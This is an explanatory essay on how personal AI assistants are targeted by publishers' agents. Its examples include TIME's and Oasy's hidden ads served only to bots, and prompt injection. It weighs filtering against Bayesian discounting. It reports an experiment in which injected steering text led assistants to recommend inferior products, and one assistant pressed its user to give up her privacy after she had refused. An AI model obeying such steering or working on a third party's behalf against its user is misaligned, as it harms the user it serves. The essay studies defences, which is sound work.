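# How a personal AI assistant should treat persuasion from publishers' agents

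## How publishers' agents reach a personal assistant

A personal AI assistant is an agent that selects, summarises, buys or negotiates on behalf of one user. As people hand over more of their reading and shopping, publishers have begun to address the assistant instead of the person. A publisher here is anyone who produces content and gains when the user sees it: news outlets, video makers and the advertisers who pay them. A publisher's agent is software that addresses the assistant on the publisher's behalf. It can be as simple as a web server that inserts extra paragraphs into a page. Some people think the assistant should ignore these messages, while others think it should treat them with suspicion, report who paid, or bargain for its user. Publishers' use of such agents is new, and the best-documented case comes from the American magazine TIME.

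### TIME's advertisements for machines

TIME began serving advertisements to AI agents on July 28, 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME Learned From a Month of Selling Ads to Bots* (2026). The first buyers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association.

In May TIME stopped admitting bots by default and drew up an allow list of about 70 exceptions, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The list includes crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) from the big AI laboratories and social platforms, as well as the tools that keep TIME's own site running. In June TIME started making a second copy of every page in Markdown, a plain-text format that drops the design and images and is easy for a language model to read. Each copy has room for one advertisement. Digiday's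 *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported that TIME charges a premium for the advertisement but would not disclose the price.

TIME had a reason to write for machines instead of relying on the banners it already sold. *When Bots Browse*, a preprint on how AI agents see web advertising, estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the web's commercial space is invisible to an agent that browses for someone. Such an agent mostly takes in text, so an advertisement has to be text to reach it.

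Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering* described in March how Mobian, an advertising technology startup, does generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means getting a brand into AI answers. Mobian works out what a brand's advertising claims, generates up to 100 prompts for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and compares the answers with those claims. It looks for places where the models leave the brand out, describe it unfavourably or get it wrong. Mobian then writes questions and answers to fill the gaps, the client approves the text, and TIME publishes it. Afterwards Mobian asks the AI services the same questions again and tracks scores for visibility, favourability and accuracy.

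The favourability score deserves some suspicion. Mobian counted 17 per cent of AI citations across 750 brands as either factually inaccurate or out of line with the brand's positioning, which are very different faults. A user gains when an assistant stops misstating a bank's fees, but it is much harder to see what she gains when it adopts the bank's preferred description of itself. Ally's marketing chief described a similar mixture to Fortune, saying that her teams feed information to language models, correct misinformation, and study what customers are trying to accomplish.

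Early press reports covered the business but not the mechanics, which outsiders worked out. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer in Germany, requested one TIME health article repeatedly, changing only the name his software sent to identify itself. Commenters on Slashdot's *Times Magazine Now Serves Ads That Only AI Chatbots Can See* quote his finding that Chrome, Safari and Google's crawler got the usual page, while crawlers belonging to Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI got Markdown.

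Kin Lane, who writes about software interfaces, ran a longer test. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found an advertisement between the headline and the article on roughly a quarter of the Markdown pages. On those pages, the advertisement made up 41 to 70 per cent of the text. Lane's first run suggested that TIME refused the live fetches an assistant makes when its user asks about a page, but a second run with different software showed that these fetches get the advertisement too. The advertisements therefore reach personal assistants as well as the crawlers that collect training data.

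The Ally advertisement opens with the label "Sponsored content. Supplied in partnership with Ally." It then gives tables of facts about the bank, with a column for sources, followed by seven questions with answers. One of them is "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?", which plenty of people ask chatbots but no reader would ask a news magazine. Lane observes that each answer names Ally first and stays vague about competitors. TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, explained in Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* that a closing notice marks the end of the advertisement.

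### Perplexity's charge and TIME's reply

Perplexity, an AI search company that also licenses TIME's journalism, objected within two weeks. Its chief communications officer, Jesse Dwyer, wrote in an email that publishers who use "deceptive advertising like markdown ads" risk a lower standing in Perplexity's search index, including a reduced trust score. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'*, which published the statement, added that Perplexity had kept the ads from influencing its agents since the first reports of them. Perplexity did not answer questions about how it defines deception or how it blocks the ads, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the block works.

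Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, replied that a model can weigh the information and use it or not, which assumes that models weigh such information well. TIME responded in September, when Howard told The Media Copilot that it had met with Perplexity, shown them the Markdown page beside the source of the ordinary page, and kept its position. He called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to a crawler. He added that Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down.

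Both companies have a point, though about different readers. No rule required TIME to add the label identifying who paid, and a crawler that reads from the top will read that label. But if the person who asked the assistant opens the article in her browser to check, she won't see the text that her assistant read.

Lane adds that an advertisement's label can be lost in retrieval. Systems that retrieve web text commonly cut a page into chunks and keep the ones that match the query, so a chunk from the middle of a long advertisement has TIME's name and authority but no label. Lane also notes that Google has long punished "cloaking", the search engines' term for showing crawlers one page and people another. TIME gives Google's crawlers the same page as a human reader. TIME's policy file leaves Anthropic off its list of admitted AI companies, but its servers give Anthropic's agents the advertisements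 anyway. None of this proves an intent to deceive, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim to be the most transparent arrangement available.

### Do the models remember the advertisement?

Howard also says that some of TIME's articles receive more AI referrals (visits from people who followed a link in an AI service) than AI citations (appearances as a source in an answer). "You can't have more referrals than you have citations," he told The Media Copilot, and he concluded that the models store what they scrape and retrieve it later. If he is right, an advertisement shown to an agent may be worth more than one shown to a person, because the agent keeps it.

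The figures show only that some links went uncounted, since every click needs a link and there were more clicks than tracked citations. TIME tracks its citations with the help of outside firms, which can't see every private answer that AI services give. An incomplete count would produce the surplus of clicks even without any memory.

It is still plausible that AI services store the pages. Search engines have always kept copies of pages, and an AI service that answers from a saved copy can cite an article without fetching it again. But a saved copy in an index is different from a lasting change in what a model says about a bank. Howard told Marketing Brew that the aim is to get brand facts into the "knowledge layer of the AI". The referral figures don't show whether that has happened, because they cover only the articles and not whether the sponsored paragraphs beside them ever appeared in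 an answer.

Advertisers have the same difficulty. Digiday's *Ads for AI agents have a measurement problem* explains that a publisher's logs can show that an agent fetched a page with an advertisement on it, but not whether the agent processed the advertisement or passed any of it to a user. Mobian's scores come from its own questions. A rise in those scores after a campaign would be some evidence that the campaign worked, but a new model version or unrelated publicity could also cause one.

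Buyers seem willing to experiment regardless. TIME has held more than 30 meetings with interested brands, and several new advertisers are launching campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a report in The Information. The summary dates the first advertisements to August, slightly later than the other accounts do. It also reports that some agent developers worry that advertisers will try to steer an agent's decisions, or even get it to take actions, without the user's knowledge.

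Oasy, a startup in Amsterdam, also serves ads to AI bots. It detects bots on a publisher's site and inserts a sponsored passage that human visitors never see. Publishers get the tool free, and advertisers pay by the number of bot visits. In The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026), Oasy's co-founder, Choy Travers, concedes that this resembles cloaking. His solution to the sponsorship label getting lost is to make each passage short enough that the label stays in the same chunk as the ad. If an AI company then strips the label, Travers holds that company responsible. The Media Copilot discloses that it runs Oasy on its own site. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* calls Oasy's approach more aggressive than TIME's. It also says the advertiser buys only a chance that some of the message will end up in an answer, which applies to both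 approaches.

### Four channels, from page text to negotiation

Text on a page is the least active way for a publisher to reach an assistant. Suppose a user asks her assistant for three articles on choosing a savings account, and the assistant finds thirty candidates. One comes from a personal-finance site that earns a commission whenever a reader opens an account at a certain bank. The site's agent lobbies the assistant to choose that article.

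The user is the assistant's principal, the party whose instructions and interests an agent should serve. The company that runs the assistant is its operator, which can have interests of its own. OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since early 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reports that Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, promises that conversations with its assistant Muse will be kept out of its advertising business. The publisher's agent also has a principal, the finance site, and does nothing improper by serving it.

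A site can write text for the assistant on its own page, as TIME and Oasy do, and wait for the assistant to visit. This text isn't always advertising. CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News* describes Skill.md, a file format in which a publisher can tell agents to keep its editorial tone, attribute quotations and include citations when they represent its work. These requests look harmless, but a publisher can use the same channel to ask the assistant to put its article first.

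A more active agent sends the assistant an unprompted notice that the savings guide has a new edition, with a link. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's assistants, called Dots, will soon have their own email addresses so that a user can copy her Dot into a conversation. But an address that accepts mail from strangers would also let a publisher choose when to contact the assistant.

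An agent that answers questions can also tailor its replies. If the user's assistant asks whether the guide covers accounts with no minimum deposit, the site's agent can shape its reply to that concern. TIME has had an agent since November 2025 that answers from its 102-year archive, as Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* (2025) reported. The company Dappier lets advertisers place their own agents inside the chatbots on publishers' sites. In AdExchanger's *Brands Can Now Deploy Their Own Agents Inside Publisher Chatbots*, Eric White, founder of the baby-monitor company Miku, said his agent "is like an advocate for us". About half of the people who engage with it click through towards a purchase. Dappier built these agents for human readers, but an assistant could ask them questions just as easily.

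The most active kind of publisher's agent negotiates. It can change what the user gets, possibly in exchange for something such as a place among the three articles or an email address. Meta already markets Muse as an agent that "books, buys and negotiates" for its owner, but publishers have been slower to build negotiating agents of their own.

The more a publisher's agent interacts with the assistant, the more it can learn about the user. Sponsored page text is much the same for every assistant that fetches it. An agent that answers questions learns from them what the user cares about, and one that negotiates can learn how much she will concede.

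### Persuasion, framing and offers

Persuasion, through any channel, is a message meant to change what the assistant believes or chooses. For example, the finance site's agent might write that its guide compares forty banks and that an editor revised it on Monday. This may be good persuasion, because both statements are relevant to the choice and the assistant can check them by opening the guide.

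Framing is harder to deal with. It presents the same facts in a different order, wording or emphasis to change the choice. Suppose the commission-paying bank offers 4 per cent interest for three months and 1 per cent after that. The site's agent starts with the 4 per cent and mentions the drop only in the last line. An assistant that checks each statement will find no error, but may still rank the article higher than if the drop had come first.

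An offer changes the terms the user gets. The site might lift its paywall for her or include a discount. OpenAds, another advertising startup, is working on a simple version. In Digiday's example, ChatGPT fetches a page for someone who wants running shoes, and OpenAds inserts an advertisement with a unique code for 10 per cent off, hoping that ChatGPT will pass the code on. Unlike framing, an offer can leave the user better off, because she pays less for the same shoes. But it can also lead the assistant to favour the discounted pair when another would have suited her better.

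In practice the three come mixed. Ally's advertisement contains checkable facts and a lot of framing, and the next one could easily include a sign-up bonus. An instruction to the assistant, such as to discard all other sources, belongs in a different category. It is prompt injection, which is text placed in the content an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction.

### Why an assistant is not just another reader

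The audience for personal assistants is growing fast from a small base. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced the assistant on September 8. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, though having an account doesn't mean using it every day. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2. Dots can watch for apartments or look for a better internet deal, and in the United States they can make purchases once the user approves.

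Claims that bots now outnumber people on the web need some care because they rest on figures that count every kind of bot. The figures come from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI crawlers alone make about one visit for every 31 human visits. Publishers who have lost human visitors to AI answers are also interested in the AI crawler figure.

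An assistant differs from a human reader partly in its thoroughness. A person skips a long block of sponsored questions and answers, but an assistant reads the whole text, and on some TIME pages most of that text is advertising. This thoroughness can also protect the user. In the savings example, the assistant can open all thirty articles, check the current rate on the bank's own page, and notice that the rate drops after three months, all in less time than a person needs to read one article. OpenAI's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, then checks the shop's price-match policy before starting a refund request. An assistant is therefore more likely than the average customer to notice small print that an advertiser expects nobody to read.

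The other difference is scale, which favours the publisher. Human readers respond differently to the same line, but millions of assistants run on the same few models, so wording that sways one of them may sway a great many. Goodhart made this his sales pitch to Digiday: "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." He overstates it somewhat, since users give their assistants different instructions, and these affect the result. In *When Bots Browse*, one agent relayed none of the advertising formats on a set of pages when its prompt was neutral, and four of them on identical pages when the prompt had a commercial slant. Even so, a publisher can test its wording on a model beforehand, which it can't do with a human stranger. Mobian already puts its questions to the big models before and after a campaign. The finance site's agent could try a hundred openings for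 its savings guide on the same model that the user's assistant runs on, and keep the best one, before she has asked for anything.

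## The view that the assistant should shut advocacy out

If a publisher can test a hundred openings on the model that will read them, the assistant's simplest defence is to read none of them. On this view, the assistant discards whatever a publisher's agent writes to persuade it and bases its choices on facts it has gathered itself. Perplexity's block on TIME's advertisements was a step in this direction.

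The first argument for shutting advocacy out is that some users turn to AI to get away from it. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, compares asking an AI about air fryers to hiring a researcher. He cites a survey by the marketing company impact.com in which 24 per cent of shoppers said they use AI to avoid sponsored results and ads. For that minority, an assistant that listens to sales talk on their behalf brings back what they were trying to avoid.

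An advocate also chooses what to mention. The finance site's agent will point out that its guide compares forty banks if forty is a lot, and leave the number out if rival guides compare sixty. Everything the agent says can be true while the assistant hears only what helps the site. A careful assistant could allow for this, but it would have to do so correctly for every wording the publisher tries.

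That is an argument for a fixed rule over case-by-case judgement, and Anthropic accepts a general version of it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer judgement to rules, but they favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. They don't apply this to advertising. Picking the wrong savings guide does little harm, so the first reason hardly applies, but the third applies well because publishers have little reason to pay for pitches that no assistant will read.

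Pachal leans against shutting advocacy out, because he thinks an AI that can solve famous mathematical problems can probably judge the commercial motive behind a brand's list of questions and answers. But an AI that is good at mathematics may still be swayed by text that somebody has tuned by testing it on the same model.

### What the developers' rules cover

The leading developers already tell their models to disregard part of what outsiders write. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Anthropic, operators and users as the three kinds of principal. Everyone and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including other people, other parties' AI agents, and "conversational inputs" such as documents, search results and tool outputs.

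Suppose the finance site's page asks Claude to rank the site's guide first and states that the guide compares forty banks. Claude should first ask who wrote the text. The site is not a principal, so Claude doesn't have to obey the request. But Claude can still consider it. In Anthropic's example, a user shows Claude an email in which somebody asks for certain things to be done. Claude shouldn't do them just because the email asks, but the fact that it asks is information Claude should use in deciding how to help the user. Similarly, the site's request is evidence that the site is trying to influence the ranking. The statement about forty banks is a claim rather than a command, so Claude can check it and use it.

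Anthropic treats other parties' agents along the same lines, using the example of a negotiation between two AI agents with different principals. Claude should be courteous to the other agent as long as that agent is courteous too, but need not follow its instructions. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. If the other agent turns out to be adversarial or ill-intentioned, Claude can treat it with suspicion.

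OpenAI reaches a similar position by ranking instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the "chain of command" at the core of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each instruction has an authority level, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz listed an earlier version's levels, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. A message from a publisher's agent doesn't come from OpenAI, the developer or the user, so it would belong at the lowest level.

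The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update revises the chain of command and adds guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

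Persuasion without instructions is a difficult case. The finance site's claims about forty banks and Monday's revision contain no instruction for the assistant to refuse, and Anthropic's other safeguards don't clearly apply. Claude should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites, but this site may be neither. Claude may also treat hostile agents with suspicion, but a polite agent promoting a decent guide isn't hostile. Under the developers' rules, the publisher has no authority over the assistant, but the assistant decides how much the publisher should influence it. Shutting advocacy out would require a stricter rule than either company has published.

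OpenAI and Anthropic also admit that their models do not fully follow the existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic has said something similar about Claude.

### Notices that steered the assistant

An experiment from October 2026 suggests how large the shortfall can be. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues studied proactive assistants, which offer suggestions without being asked. They let one product's provider write text that the assistant would read alongside that product's listing. The provider knew nothing about the user and could not change the facts in any listing.

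Each test gave the assistant a decision with three options, such as which grocery membership to buy. The simulated user had four firm requirements, plus preferences and past experiences that the assistant could look up. The provider's product always met the firm requirements, and it was the strongest option in a third of the tests, one of several reasonable choices in another third, and inferior in the rest. Wang and colleagues ran 144 tests per condition in each of three simulated environments. In PARE the assistant can consult the user's notes, in TGL the system first decides whether to interrupt the user, and in ProPerSim it retrieves memories of earlier exchanges. GPT-5, by then an older OpenAI model, played the assistant, and six models took turns playing the user.

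The steering text directed the assistant to keep the product at the centre of its proposal, connect the product to what it knew about the user, and offer help with the next step. In the neutral condition the text contained no such directions. The table shows how often the simulated users chose the provider's product.

| Environment | Neutral text, all tests | Steering text, all tests | Steering text, inferior product |
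|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 50.0–89.6% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 12.5–58.3% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 16.7–29.2% |

The last column gives the range across the six simulated users. With neutral text, none of them chose the inferior product. In one test, the user needed a gateway (software that controls access to a web service). The provider's gateway would take 154 hours of engineering work, compared with 134 and 140 for its rivals, and had weaker diagnostics. With neutral text, GPT-5 recommended a rival and marked the provider's gateway "Not recommended". With steering text and identical facts, it recommended the provider's gateway, explained how well it suited the user's small policy file, and offered to prepare the configuration, and the user accepted.

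The overall jump in PARE somewhat overstates the harm. When GPT-5 played both roles with neutral text, the user chose anything in only about 36 per cent of tests, and the assistant never connected the provider's product to the user's notes. So the steering text partly made GPT-5 do something useful that it hadn't been doing. But this doesn't explain the results for inferior products, because a better-informed assistant should have recommended a rival.

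Tailoring the pitch to the user raised acceptance the most. In the same PARE tests, the instruction to favour the product raised its acceptance from 11.8 to 43.8 per cent. Adding the instruction to connect the product to the user's circumstances raised acceptance to 79.9 per cent, whereas adding only the offer of help lowered it to 34.0. Wang and colleagues also replayed some of the proposals to simulated users. More than doubling a proposal's length barely increased acceptance, and users rejected every proposal whose configuration didn't match their needs. The assistant already had information about the user and wrote the personal part of the pitch itself, so the provider didn't have to learn anything about her.

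Wang and colleagues also tested five models other than GPT-5 as the assistant, with GPT-5 as the user, and acceptance rose in all fifteen combinations of model and environment. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the more resistant, but its acceptance rate in PARE still rose from 31.3 to 50.0 per cent.

A smaller experiment used 25 notices asking for things such as unpaid work or product feedback, and allowed up to five exchanges between assistant and user. The steering text was in attached data that the assistant could read but the user could not. With GPT-5 in both roles, the steering text raised the share of conversations in which the assistant supported the provider's goal from 32 to 92 per cent, and the share in which the user fully consented from 8 to 24 per cent. The effect on consent was less consistent with other models. When Gemini 3 Pro played the user, full consent fell from 4 per cent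 to zero.

One notice came from a software vendor that wanted to publish a customer's private thank-you message. The user refused. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as her assistant, suggested that she reconsider and let the vendor use only her first name and a generic description. It helped her decline after she refused again, but she had to defend her decision against her own assistant first.

Wang and colleagues tested no defences and simulated all their users, so the percentages don't predict how often real people would give in. Their steering text was prompt injection rather than honest advocacy, because it gave directions and falsely presented them as coming from the platform or the user's saved preferences. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should not obey such text, yet it affected Claude Opus 4.6.

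Stopping an assistant just before it acts might not help much. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before its Dots assistants act. But in the experiment, the user approved the choice herself after reading reasons her assistant had written. A filter would have to work earlier, before the publisher's text reaches the model that advises her. The neutral condition roughly approximates a perfect filter, since it kept all the facts and removed the steering. Whether a real filter could come close is untested.

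### A strict filter on the savings request

An assistant could remove the advocacy from its sources but keep the sources themselves. This is more practical than dropping every source with something to sell, which would leave very little to read about shopping. Pachal cites a study in which 86 per cent of AI answers drew on at least one page with a commercial disclosure.

One way to shut advocacy out is to use two models. The first reads the publishers' pages and messages but has no information about the user. It fills in a fixed form for each candidate and discards the rest. The second has the user's information and makes the choice, but receives only the completed forms. This separation is meant to prevent the tailoring that worked so well on GPT-5, because neither model has both the pitch and the user's private details. The forms should hold only numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers, since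 a free-text field would let the pitch reach the second model.

In the savings example, the form for each article might record when the site last revised it, how many banks it compares, whether it explains what happens after an introductory rate ends, and whether the site earns a commission. The reader could also check five of the article's interest rates against the banks' own pages and record how many were wrong. The form has no place for words like "trusted" and "essential", which the finance site's agent may have used to describe its guide, but the reader can include the agent's claims about forty banks and Monday's revision if they can be confirmed.

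The form also covers the finance site's featured account, whose rate drops from 4 to 1 per cent after three months. On $10,000, ignoring compounding, the account earns $100 in the first three months and $75 in the next nine, or $175 over the year. A rival account that pays a steady 2.5 per cent would earn $250. An article that recommends the first account to people saving for a year gives poor advice, and the form can record this however late the article mentions the drop.

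### Selected facts and the seller's own news

A filter that removes adjectives can still let through a one-sided selection of facts. The finance site's agent could send ten true, checkable statements about the featured account and leave out a withdrawal fee. All ten would pass the filter, and the account would look better than it is.

A defender of the filter can reply that the assistant should choose the questions on its form before it reads any message. If the form has a line for withdrawal fees, the reader must fill it in for every account, using the bank's terms if the article doesn't mention the fees, and a missing answer shows up as a blank. This partly answers the objection, because the publisher no longer controls which facts count.

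Even if publishers' agents can only fill in a form, someone still has to decide what the form covers. A form that ranks accounts by first-year return puts an account with a steady rate ahead of one with an introductory offer. That is wrong for a user who needs her money back in three months, because she would earn $100 from the introductory offer and only $62.50 from the steady rate. The assistant can ask how long she plans to save, but it can't ask about everything the form leaves out. The operator probably writes the form, and it may sell advertising itself. Forms also suit bank accounts better than they suit articles. The best reason to read a guide may be its unusually clear explanation of how to choose an account, which a form would leave out along with the sales talk.

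The other difficulty is that some useful facts come only from the interested party. A bank may raise its rate before any comparison site updates its figures. The finance site may find a mistake in its own table and send a correction. An assistant that ignored every message from publishers' agents would give the user worse advice, because it would rely on the old rate and the uncorrected table.

The filter could admit such news without admitting advocacy if the assistant treated a notice as a reason to look something up and never as evidence. When the bank announces a new rate, the assistant opens the bank's published terms and records the rate for new customers. It can confirm the site's correction in the same way. This works well for prices because the seller sets them and the assistant can check them before the user commits to anything.

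Publishers would still choose which news to send. A bank has good reason to announce a rise in its interest rate but not a cut, so an assistant that checks only the accounts it hears about will learn about rises sooner than cuts. It could recheck all the accounts whenever one bank writes, which takes more work but removes most of the advantage a bank gains by choosing what to announce.

Criticism of a rival is harder to handle. Suppose the finance site's agent says that the top-ranked guide recommends a closed account, or that the guide's method ignores fees. The site wants the top place for itself, but it may well be right. The assistant can check whether the account is closed, as it would any other fact. But to judge whether ignoring fees makes the comparison unreliable, it has to follow the site's argument, which a strict filter would have removed.

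## The view that the assistant should hear advocates and discount for their interest

On this view, the assistant should treat everything publishers' agents send as a careful person would treat the finance site's complaint about its rival. It should listen, remember who is making the claim, and look into it. Pachal comes close to this position when he writes that users trust an AI to weigh every factor, "sponsorship included", and return the best answer.

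To discount a claim for the sender's interest, the assistant should ask how likely the sender would be to send the same message if the claim were false. It should not discount everything a sender says by the same amount. A bank gains from announcing its own interest rate, yet the announcement is nearly always true, because new customers would quickly notice a false one.

### The arithmetic of a biased recommendation

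Suppose that 30 per cent of a publisher's articles suit the user. The assistant's prior, or starting probability, that any one article suits her is then 0.3. The publisher's agent says that a particular article suits her. If the agent says this about every article, its claim carries no information and the probability stays at 0.3.

A more selective agent says "yes" for 90 per cent of suitable articles and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones. Out of 100 articles, it recommends 27 of the 30 that suit the user and 14 of the 70 that don't. A "yes" is therefore right in 27 cases out of 41. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

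(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

The assistant sets the discount by comparing the agent's two rates. Here the ratio is 0.9 to 0.2, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 4.5. For the agent that always says "yes", the ratio is 1, so a "yes" doesn't change the odds.

Listening to the selective agent makes the user better off. Suppose the assistant recommends an article only if it has at least a 50% chance of suiting her. Without the agent, the assistant recommends nothing, which is the right decision for 70 articles out of 100. With the agent, it makes the right decision for 83, recommending 27 suitable articles and skipping 56 unsuitable ones. The agent's "no" is stronger evidence than its "yes", since only 3 of the 59 articles it turns down would have suited her.

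These figures depend heavily on how often the agent recommends unsuitable articles. If it recommends 40 per cent of them instead of 20, a "yes" raises the probability only to 0.49, and the assistant should leave the article out. The assistant can't learn this rate from the message, because a careless agent can describe itself as careful. It needs a record of how the agent's earlier recommendations turned out, which an operator could compile across many users. It should also settle on the rates before it reads the pitch, since a good pitch makes its sender look reliable. The steering experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that today's models can stick to such a discount.

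Repetition can also mislead. If another site run by the same company also says "yes", an assistant that counts this as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 4.5 again and reach a probability of 0.90. If both sites simply follow company policy, the probability should stay at 0.66.

### When talk costs nothing

It isn't obvious why a publisher's agent would ever say "no". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what a better-informed party reveals when messages are free, which economists call cheap talk, and the two sides want different things. It finds that the sender gives a rough category instead of the exact truth, and that the category can still be informative.

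In their model, the sender observes a number and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing its own part. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true number. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and corrected them, so the theorem stands.

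In the standard example, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Here it measures how well the guide suits the user. The assistant wants to rate the guide at its true value, while the site's agent wants a rating 0.1 higher. If the assistant believed exact figures, the agent would add 0.1 to each. The assistant would learn to subtract it, the agent would add more, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

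Despite this pressure, the agent can still report honestly using two rough categories. It calls a guide "weak" if its value is below 0.3 and "strong" otherwise, and the assistant rates the guide at the middle of that range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". Suppose the true value is 0.2 and the agent would like a rating of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the agent truthfully says "weak". At the cut-off of 0.3, the agent wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both ratings.

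The number of categories shrinks as interests diverge. If *b* is the gap between the ratings the two sides want, *N* categories are possible only when 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A gap of 0.05 allows three categories and a gap of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more there is only one, so the assistant learns nothing.

The commission-earning finance site is worse than any of these cases, because it wants the top place however poorly its guide fits. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that no equilibrium is informative when the sender always wants the same action. An agent that always says "yes" is such a sender. A publisher that sells monthly subscriptions has interests closer to the user's, because she may cancel if its articles disappoint her. The assistant should therefore find out how a publisher earns money before believing that the publisher's agent is selective.

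### Why silence counts against a seller

Many of a publisher's claims can be checked, so a lie would be discovered. But the publisher can still omit facts, such as the featured account's withdrawal fee. A strict filter can catch an omission only through its own list of questions, while a reader who considers the sender's motives can also learn from the omission itself.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the reasoning with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller can't lie on the label. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, buyers should expect an empty box.

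The same reasoning works for fees. Suppose banks charge $0, $10, $20 or $30 for a withdrawal, and each fee is equally common. The bank that charges nothing will advertise that. The average fee among the remaining banks is now $20, so the $10 bank looks better if it discloses its fee, and then so does the $20 bank. Only the $30 bank has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the assistant can infer that a bank that doesn't disclose its fee charges $30.

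Grossman's proof shows that even a monopolist, who might seem to have the least need to be frank, ends up revealing its quality. The seller names a set of possible qualities that must include the true one. If sellers of high and low quality named the same set, buyers would offer a price between the two, and the high-quality seller would earn more by proving its exact quality. Sellers of different quality therefore can't keep naming the same set.

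Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything he withholds is as bad as it could be. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Milgrom's model has a second equilibrium that resembles shutting advocacy out. The buyer ignores every report, so the salesman has no reason to make a useful one, and the buyer therefore loses nothing by ignoring him. Milgrom rejects this equilibrium as unnatural because a buyer who received a precise and relevant report would want to act on it. But an operator could program an assistant to ignore every report. Publishers would then have no reason to send useful messages, and the useless ones they sent would seem to justify the policy.

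Sellers often have a good excuse for leaving facts out, because nobody would read the full list. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable facts up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the weakest one she heard. A bank may give a person only ten facts out of forty to save her time, but it has much less reason to do so with an assistant, which can read far more.

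The excuse that the sender doesn't know is harder to dismiss. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) shows that a seller with bad news can hide among sellers who have no news. Suppose 50 of 100 savings guides have accurate rate tables, and 60 of the 100, half of them accurate, have been audited. Publishers release the 30 good results. They release nothing for the other 70 guides, 20 of which are accurate but unaudited. Silence therefore lowers the chance that a guide is accurate from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent. Assuming that every silent publisher is hiding bad results would be unfair to a small publisher that can't afford an audit, and the user would miss some good articles.

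A publisher can also tailor what it omits to the person. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model senders who use what they know about the receiver to choose which facts to show. The paper finds that both sides can benefit, since a user who will need her money in three months, for example, has little use for the rate in month nine. The outcome depends on the amount of competition and on whether receivers are wary. An assistant that doesn't realise the publisher has information about the user will mistake a tailored selection for a typical one.

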